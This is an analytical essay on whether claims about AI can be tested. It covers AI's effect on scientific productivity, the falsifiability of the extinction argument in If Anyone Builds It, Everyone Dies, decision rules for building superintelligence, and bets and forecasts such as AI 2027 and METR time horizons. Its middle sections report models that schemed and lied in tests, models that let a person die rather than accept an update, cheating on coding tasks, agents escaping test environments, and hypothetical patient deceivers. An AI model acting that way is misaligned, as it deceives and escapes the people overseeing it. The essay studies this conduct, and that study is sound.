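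However, a system can find a larger share of cancers without saving more lives. Suppose screening finds 74 cancers and misses 26, which women discover later. If a new system finds the same 74 and another 30 that would never have caused harm, the detection rate rises from 74% to 80% (104 of 130), but the system still misses the same 26. The better measure is how many cancers appear between screenings. In the Swedish trial, these were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. It will take years to learn whether fewer women die, which is the delay Kelly had in mind.

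Even so, unlike the people making grand promises, the trial's researchers named the problem, measured the result against ordinary practice, and could have found that AI made no difference. One cancer test that improves detection by about seven percentage points is far short of a 95% fall in cancer deaths, but people can use it now.

Kelly argues that a general machine will never do everything as well as specialised ones, because every design involves trade-offs. Amodei replies, in effect, that we can have both kinds of machine. He regards AlphaFold as a "narrow tool in a narrow domain" and expects general systems to build more tools like it. He wants a virtual biologist that chooses the question, designs the experiment and tells people or robots how to run it, which a system built only to read mammograms could never do.

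An informal poll suggests that many scientists would prefer a general research assistant to a specialised tool. *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, from sciencenews.dk, quotes Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University, who asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their research. Few people raise a hand. When Xu offers them a junior PhD student instead, perhaps 80% to 90% say yes. This favours general-purpose capability, but a junior PhD student is far less capable than a superintelligence would be. Much of the benefit might come from general systems that are merely competent and cheap.

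### Seven hours a week

AI is already changing scientific work, but so far much less than the promises imply. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), by a team from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, has the most useful figures. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that would let a scientist do about 18% more of the same work. Altman wrote in June 2025 that scientists were already telling OpenAI they were two or three times more productive. Some may be, but the average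 gain in this survey is far smaller, even though it came out more than a year later, when models were better.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. This follows from Amdahl's arithmetic. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises its supply of ideas from ten a month to thirty, its backlog will grow by twenty a month. Google DeepMind's researchers expect the same difficulty. The company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of them, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

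Extra ideas may still be useful even if the backlog of untested ones grows. A laboratory that tests the best ten of thirty ideas should learn more than it did when it had only ten to test. The benefit depends on how well someone ranks the ideas, and *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing by plausibility, cost and how much uncertainty a result would remove. It describes biomedical work with Google's Co-Scientist in which human experts still decided which hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

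Laboratories could test the ranking directly by having an AI and a panel of experts each pick a hundred hypotheses from a large untested set, then running all the experiments without telling the staff who had picked which. If the AI's choices succeeded several times as often as the experts', Amodei would have good evidence that better thinking can shorten the seven years as well as the three. If they did no better, faster thinking would mostly add to the number of hypotheses waiting to be tested.

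## The charge that arguments for AI extinction cannot be falsified

The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the claim in full. Nobody can safely test this forecast, whereas a laboratory can test an AI's ideas for new drugs before anyone relies on them.

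*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies that the book offers almost no evidence and its method is closer to theology than to science. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Predictions about weaker systems

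Read literally, the book's claim is falsifiable. A superintelligence built with today's methods that left people alive would refute it, though defenders of the claim could still say that the machine was not really superintelligent or that its makers had used different methods. But people could run this test only by taking the risk the book warns about, and if the claim were true, nobody would survive to learn the result.

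Barnett and colleagues therefore call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that demanding an unfriendly superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they ask that a theory about deep learning, the method behind current AI, also make testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence.

It is fair to ask advocates for predictions that can be checked before the final outcome. An astronomer who forecasts an asteroid strike can also say where the asteroid will be next Tuesday, and other astronomers can check. Advocates often reply that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, as in the chess analogy. But such forecasts usually imply something about the intermediate steps too. Someone who predicts that an ice cube will melt can also predict that it will be smaller in ten minutes, even without knowing which corner will melt first.

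A forecast can fail this test and still be true, because a danger might appear only above some threshold of ability. Its defenders would then have less evidence for it and should be less confident.

### Six cases of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do have a theory about current systems. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. They expect an AI's drives to match its developers' wishes under ordinary conditions but diverge from them under unusual ones.

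The book's online appendix offers six cases of such divergence under the question *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*

| Case | What happened | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Lied about its goals, faked legal documents and schemed in tests | This was an early version, and Anthropic thought the released one was roughly in line with other models |
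| Ten models in an Anthropic test | Nine chose to let a person die rather than accept an update | The scenario was hypothetical, and the models may have been acting a part |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cheated on hard coding tasks | Anthropic called this occasional |
| Grok | Praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler" | It followed a change to its instructions |
| ChatGPT | Flattered users excessively | It followed an update |
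| Several chatbots | Encouraged users' delusions, sometimes with tragic results | Some users were probably already vulnerable |

The appendix concludes that these cases are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and that they contradict the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every case is "distinctly human", since Hitler was a person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare in AIs, and that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent machines with similar morals.

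S.K., who answered the essay almost line by line on the forum LessWrong, offered a better example of an alien drive. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also pointed out that Grok's instructions had only told it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims. Grok responded by calling itself MechaHitler, which few people would do.

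Both sides can claim some support from the six cases because they make different comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that alien drives and human drives each gave an 80% chance of a list roughly like this one, and that "easy to make nice" gave 20%. Someone who started out thinking the three theories equally likely would now give the first two 44% each and the third 11%. The appendix is right that the cases favour alien drives over "easy to make nice", here by a likelihood ratio of four to one, but they would not favour alien drives over human ones.

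Barnett and colleagues go further and say that the cases are evidence for human drives. I expect they are only weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing, so their misbehaviour will often look human whatever causes it.

 

The appendix also describes behaviour that is harder to call human. GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other models considered delightful, and a Claude model playing Minecraft kept walling players into a small box to protect them. The essay discusses neither example.

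### What each theory predicted beforehand

The appendix says that the cases look like what its theory predicts, but it cites no earlier prediction of them. The three theories do suggest different observations, and either side could have written down something like this:

| Theory | In ordinary use | Under unusual conditions | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | Mostly friendly | Strange failures that nobody intended | Good behaviour in new and stressful situations |
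| Human drives | Mostly friendly | Failures that people also commit | Repeated failures with no human parallel |
| Easy to make nice | Friendly | Few failures, and fewer in each version | Serious failures that survive attempts to fix them |

The history of the "alien drives" claim raises a further problem. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, notes that it treats the way developers "grow" modern AIs as a reason to expect alien values. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change as it rapidly improved itself. Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Two separate arguments can support the same conclusion, but if it would have followed from either kind of AI, learning which kind developers built is weak evidence for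 it.

The "human drives" theory is no easier to refute. Barnett and colleagues introduced it in reply to a list of known cases, and human behaviour includes both murder and self-sacrifice. The theory's supporters could explain even the Minecraft player's behaviour as that of an overprotective parent. Like Popper's psychoanalyst, they could explain almost anything a machine did.

Some of the failures were also known long before the book. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum cited a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the program for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot collected rewards by driving back and forth along one straight section of track. Nearly everyone who knew this work would have expected later AIs to cheat sometimes, so Claude's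 cheating on coding tasks does little to support alien drives in particular.

### Whether friendly behaviour counts

Barnett and colleagues think the appendix ignores the best evidence, which is that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that were not in the training data, and hardly ever catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train models until they sound friendly, so a friendly tone is little evidence of the models' drives. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they add that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.

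They are right about ordinary conversations. If both theories predict a polite answer to a question about tax, the likelihood ratio is one, and it stays at one even after a million such answers. But according to the appendix, unusual conditions reveal an AI's real drives, so good behaviour under those conditions has to count in the AI's favour.

Suppose someone considers alien drives and benign drives equally likely. Alien drives give a 90% chance of serious misbehaviour in a new stress test, and benign drives give 30%. If the model misbehaves, the probability of alien drives rises to 75%. If it behaves well, the odds become 10 to 70, and the probability falls to 12.5%. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the starting probability:

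0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%

If an AI's misbehaviour is evidence for alien drives, its good behaviour must be some evidence against them. If Yudkowsky and Soares would have been just as confident without the six cases, the cases do not support their view.

Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AIs to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. The comparison is only partly fair, because people have long experience of colleagues, and nobody trained the colleague by rewarding every appearance of generosity. But it exposes a weakness in the appendix's claim that most possible goals behind friendly role-play would lead to disaster. Even if that is true, it does not show that disaster is probable, because training does not pick goals at random from all possible ones.

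In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the key question is which mechanisms produce an AI's nice behaviour. Researchers may eventually be able to answer it by examining a model's internal workings, which would be better evidence than any number of polite conversations with the model.

### Events that nobody should try

One defence is that falsifiability is the wrong standard for predictions of disaster. Nobody has fought a full nuclear war, yet it would be absurd to wait for one before taking the warnings seriously.

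However, warnings about nuclear war rest on extensive evidence. Governments have set off about two thousand nuclear explosions in tests, and two bombs destroyed cities in 1945. Forecasts of what hundreds of bombs would do extend measurements of what one does. Nobody has comparable measurements for superintelligence. Kraus also points out that nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while the precursors of a superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

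The defence shows that people can reasonably act on a forecast without testing all of it, but they still need evidence for its parts.

### Testing the premises one at a time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for AI catastrophe into a series of premises in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

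| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AIs that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AIs without a dangerous tendency to seek power than to build tempting ones that have it | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
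| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Because the argument is split into premises, a critic can attack a particular one, and new evidence can change one probability without changing the rest. For example, anyone who thinks events have already shown the first two premises to be true can set both to 100%, which raises the product to about 10%.

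The best objection is that both sides accept the premises that are easiest to test. Barnett and colleagues also expect people to build very capable AIs, so the arrival of such systems doesn't favour Carlsmith's view over theirs. The fourth premise is more useful, because damage can be measured and could become serious well before extinction. The fifth can't be tested safely. Dividing an argument into many steps can also make its conclusion look less likely than it should, since ten premises at 80% each multiply to 11%, and people may overlook other routes to the same result.

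Carlsmith has since examined the book's argument in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. The argument's first premise is that AIs built with current methods will have alien motivations. Carlsmith doubts this because early training on human writing plausibly gives AIs many human-like concepts. He also questions whether disaster would follow if the premise were true.

Researchers can also test the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection could change only genes, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network and so gives much closer control over the result. They think human learning is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that developers have little fine control in practice, because they use a simple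 training rule and often guess at what to reward. S.K. added that cultures have condemned extramarital sex without eliminating it. Experiments that train models towards a chosen value and then test them in very different situations would be more informative than either analogy.

### The first attempt that matters

Yudkowsky and Soares discount experiments on current AIs because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods also have to work on the first system that could. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler compares this to landing on Mars, since engineers can only approximate the conditions beforehand. The Mars Polar Lander apparently crashed because of something its engineers had not anticipated.

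Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They use Microsoft as an example of something between powerless and all-powerful, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage, during which people will be able to find and correct problems. Kraus also thinks the book fails to show why the division would be sharp.

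Gradual progress does not remove the first critical attempt, but it could make that attempt much safer. Suppose it takes ten generations to reach a system that could defeat humanity, and safety methods have a 5% chance of failing badly at each step. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Suppose AI advances in ten steps, each with a 5% chance of failure, so that the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. If people can notice and repair failures in the first nine steps, only the 5% risk at the last step threatens everyone. If a single leap covers the same distance and carries the whole 40% risk, people have no chance to learn from smaller failures. Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not depend on very fast progress. He is right that some system has to be the first dangerous one, but near-certain failure is hard to justify without a large jump, as Collier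 argues.

The calculation assumes that people notice the failures. S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which a company improves its AIs step by step but misses a serious problem because nobody can read one model's reasoning. A perfectly patient deceptive AI would behave well until it was sure of winning, so no behavioural test could distinguish it from an honest system. The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest against this scenario, because the theory predicts that the evidence will look reassuring.

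Even this theory has some consequences that could be observed earlier. AIs are unlikely to become perfect deceivers all at once, so clumsy ones should appear first, and researchers should catch some of them. The early version of Claude Opus 4 fits that prediction. If researchers with good access to many generations of models found no attempts at deception, the theory would become less likely.

### Logic, evidence and reassurance

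Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it unfair to accept only empirical evidence. One argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a much more capable AI might do so. Logical arguments are evidence too, and some dangers may not appear in weak systems.

This defence supports concern much better than it supports near-certainty. An argument that a machine could deceive people doesn't show how often such machines would try, or how often they would succeed. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. A number that high needs much more support than an argument that something is possible. Barnett and colleagues also did consider theory, and spent a section of their essay on the comparison with evolution.

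Another reader called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous. S.K. wrote that if AIs have human drives, making them safe may be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from supporting Nazism. A third reader answered that alien preferences are central to the book's argument, even if other arguments don't need them. So Barnett and colleagues could be right about human drives, and refute the book's main premise, without showing that superintelligence would be safe.

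Advocates also say the sceptics' reassurance is no more testable than their own warning. If two theories predict the same observations until it is too late, a lack of tests is no reason to prefer either. This is true, but sceptics can appeal to experience. Barnett and colleagues point out that cars, planes and electricity became safer as engineers tried them, observed accidents and made changes. The best answer is that humanity survived the accidents that taught those lessons, but might not survive an accident with a superintelligence.

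The sceptics' own theory should also be falsifiable. If repeated improvement makes AI safe, serious misbehaviour should become rarer as developers work on it, even in more capable models. The essay cites the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 but does not specify how bad an incident would have to be, or how long a problem would have to last, to count against the theory.

### Incidents and measurements in 2026

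New evidence has emerged in the year since the essay was published. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

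These incidents are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that AIs are "easy to make nice". They are weaker evidence that AIs have alien drives, because an agent may cross a boundary to finish its task, as an overeager employee might. They also partly support Barnett and colleagues, since the companies noticed the problems, and OpenAI stopped work and changed its procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the systems were still too weak to resist being stopped.

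In early December the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The testing company Artificial Analysis had ranked Astra and Fable as the top two models overall in November, so more capable models do not always cheat more. The nearly eightyfold difference between the lowest and highest rates also suggests that developers' choices greatly affect how often models cheat. This favours the view that repeated improvement works, unless the models that cheated least were just better at recognising a test.

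Research on training has supported both sides. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reported experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, which shows that good behaviour can carry over to quite different situations. Training it on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares' concern that developers may remove a symptom and leave the cause. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

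Yudkowsky and Soares had already responded to earlier evidence that good behaviours tend to occur together, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They argue that a model switches between personas, and that the machinery choosing among them is what matters. That may be true, but they would need to say what result would show that this machinery had improved.

Finding no AI plots is stronger evidence that there are none if monitoring was likely to catch them. If monitoring would catch 95% of plots, finding nothing is 20 times as likely when there is no plot as when there is one. If it would catch only 20%, finding nothing is only 1.25 times as likely. In October the evaluation group METR reported that when its testing began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs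 for its most capable models, so finding no plots from now on will be stronger evidence than finding none before.

### Deciding without a test

People have to decide whether to build more powerful AIs before these disputes are settled. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski first released *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. The paper is about missing data rather than extinction, but its methods are useful here. Dominitz and Manski study identification problems, which more data of the same kind cannot solve.

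Suppose 70% of the people polled respond, and 80% of those respondents say yes. Without assumptions about the rest, the share of everyone polled who would say yes could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Polling ten times as many people with the same response rate would not narrow that range. With superintelligence, all the data are missing, so observation alone allows any probability of disaster from 0 to 100%. People can narrow the range only by making assumptions about how closely a superintelligence would resemble current AIs. Dominitz and Manski warn that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

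They call a strong belief without a credible basis "incredible certitude", and a clash between two such beliefs "dueling certitudes". Yudkowsky's 99.5% may be an example of incredible certitude. Another possible example comes from a reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, who put the chance of any one person or AI dominating all others within ten years below 0.001%, and called the figure a guess.

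Decision theory starts with a list of possible actions and a list of possible states of the world, and scores each combination. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Current safety methods would work | They would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 100 | 0 |
| Build slowly and stop at serious warnings | 90 | 20 |
| Never build | 50 | 50 |

Extinction scores 0, and stopping in time scores 50. The score of 20 assumes that if the methods would fail, slow builders have a 40% chance of stopping in time and a 60% chance of causing extinction.

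The first step is to reject any action that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Building at full speed while skipping a free and useful safety check is one example, and both sides should be able to reject it. None of the three actions in the table can be eliminated this way, so the choice depends on which rule people use:

- Expected welfare multiplies each score by its probability. It favours full speed if the chance that the methods would fail is below 33%, slow building between 33% and 57%, and never building above that.
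- Maximin chooses the action with the best worst case, which is never building.
- Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available in the same state, and chooses the action with the smallest maximum shortfall. The largest shortfalls are 50 for full speed, 30 for slow building and 50 for never building, so it chooses slow building.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the last two rules. They give different answers here because minimax regret also counts the cures and wealth that people would lose by never building a machine that would have been safe. Neither rule requires a probability of extinction, which is an advantage when nobody can defend an estimate.

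The decision depends as much on the scores given to the outcomes as on the rule. If extinction scores −1,000 instead of 0, minimax regret also favors never building superintelligence, and expected welfare does so once the chance of failure exceeds about 6%. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery supports building it, because he gives a low score to a future in which everyone now alive dies of old age. Much of the argument about extinction is therefore about values, which experiments on AI will not settle.

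The list of states can also be too short. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats the book as a proposal to pause or constrain development and asks why it considers only loss of control. People might also use AI to make biological weapons, or institutions might slowly weaken as machines take over their work. Adding these dangers to the list could change the scores for all three actions.

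Building AI slowly deserves its higher score only if warnings make people stop. Barnett and colleagues could name an incident that would persuade them to support a halt, and Yudkowsky and Soares could name a result that would persuade them to allow another generation of models. Without such commitments, a slower schedule would give people more time but no agreed way to act on what they learned.

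## Bets and dated forecasts about advanced AI

People who disagree about AI sometimes commit themselves in advance by betting or publishing dated forecasts, but it can be surprisingly hard to find something to bet on. In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, about how suddenly very powerful AI would arrive. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion on training one model. But these events might happen, if at all, only shortly before the outcome they were arguing about. The two also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, and found no clean disagreements "that would resolve before the end of days".

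### A gold medal by 2025

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which talented school pupils get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and wrote a rule for deciding which problem that was.

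Even these terms left unclear whether the AI had to be finished before the contest. Yudkowsky had first spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which would have allowed an AI finished after that summer's contest. Christiano argued for the stricter reading on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on that year's problems, and the market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's agreement. Both systems missed the sixth problem, the hardest by Christiano's rule. He was right about that, but Yudkowsky had given no figure of his own, so the result doesn't show that Christiano was the better forecaster.

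If we take Yudkowsky's forecast as 16% and Christiano's as 8%, the likelihood ratio is two. A reader who began with even odds should move to two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, or 67%. Christiano called this one bit of credit, because a bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. The same reader would then have moved only to 52% for Christiano.

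Even 67% is probably too high. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, so the result tests their guesses about one contest more than their views of AI. One reader suggested a ratio of 1.05, which would move even odds to 51%, and Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable. He had written beforehand that the result would bear little on deep facts about intelligence. The result lends almost no support to Yudkowsky's argument about extinction.

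Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely. Soon after Christiano's post, a reader's bets lowered the prediction market price from 58% to 40%. Someone who had used 40% as their forecast would have earned two and a half times as much credit as Yudkowsky and five times as much as Christiano.

Christiano published how he would change his mind, which is rarer than betting. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds.

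### Alexander's and Marcus's wagers

Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus argued in 2022 about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, but they placed their bets with other people. Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes. One was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, in a post listed in *Gary Marcus*, an index to his blog. He withdrew the claim after readers objected that details in the pictures were wrong, but won in 2025 with a newer OpenAI model.

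This doesn't settle the argument with Marcus. In a later exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus asked which of his claims had turned out to be wrong, and said his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not be enough. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software tools as well as data. Neither man had specified a system that was larger but otherwise unchanged, so later successes do not show which of them was right.

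Marcus offered most of his bets to Elon Musk, who had predicted artificial general intelligence by 2029. Other people added money until the pool reached $500,000, and Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet, but Musk did not reply (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). One test required AI to understand a film and a novel. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the judges would have to choose obscure works, because models train on extensive commentary about famous ones. When Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered another bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor proposed raising it to $10 million. By any ordinary reading, Musk's deadline passed without such a system.

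Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they wrote together, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Risking $20,000 to win $2,000 makes sense only for someone at least 91% confident of winning. Three of the tasks are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, so AI must do at least one of these to reach eight. The bet is still open, and the judges may have to decide whether proving a famous theorem counts as Nobel-calibre, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

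Sceptics have lost bets too. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with a third author, offered to bet against the claim that AI could well become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two people accepted, according to their *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023. They had chosen terms under which they could lose, and they had underestimated the pace of progress, but this doesn't make them wrong about extinction.

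### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story containing dozens of events, whereas a bet usually tests one. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarises the plot as AI agents by 2026, fully automated coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion late that year. The story has two endings, an AI takeover and a sort of utopia. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicted in an interview that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

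In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table shows some of them, along with a few that fall due later.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that run errands, but few people use them | Mid-2025 | Right |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, up from 72% | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
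| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion | Late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| AI speeds up AI software research 1.9 times | End of 2026 | Disputed |
| Coding fully automated | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

The AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's final run to superintelligence takes up 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between December 2027 and July 2029. The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. Another reasonable measure, the median of the individual predictions, was 84%, which would put the end of the run in mid-2028, about a year earlier.

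One of the published graphs also contained an error. AI's progress on long coding tasks was at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected curve from the same model. Critics can fairly hold forecasters to the graph they published, though the corrected curve is the better test of the reasoning. In reply to an outside assessment by Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a very low mark for AI's help with research likewise came mostly from a change in their own estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

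By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, and the group also conceded that this had not happened.

The dates have moved both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes came partly from new data and partly from a judgement. Kokotajlo, impressed by one Claude model, decided that such an AI would need to handle one-year tasks rather than three-year tasks. With his four-month doubling time for task length, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing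 in November that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all".

Forecasters should revise their forecasts as evidence comes in, and this group publishes its reasons. Because the forecast changes, readers should score the April 2025 version separately. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, the original scenario will have been wrong about the date, whatever Kokotajlo was predicting by then.

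The November change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's figure isn't directly comparable with the scenario's, because METR attributed most but not all of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for 60% of a doubling, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast, short of the scenario's 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models, according to Mother Jones.

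*AI 2040*, the sequel AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A world without superintelligence in 2035 would therefore be consistent with the scenario if governments had acted, but also with the view that superintelligence is much harder to build than the group thinks. Since August, the group's forecasts have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. That makes them more useful to governments deciding whether to slow development, but harder to refute, because any serious regulation would mean the condition was not met.

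### How long a task AI can do

METR's measurements are the nearest thing to a shared yardstick for these forecasts. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on 20 November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A forecast that simply extended the seven-month trend would have given only about seven hours for that date, which is much too low.

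*AI 2027* forecast too fast a rise in the same measure. In February its authors said that progress at the scenario's speed would bring a horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. They were referring to the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. Even ignoring that difference, public models would need almost eight more months at the current rate to get from 27 hours to 120, though unreleased models may be closer.

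The 27-hour figure is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the 27 hours could be 12 or 62.

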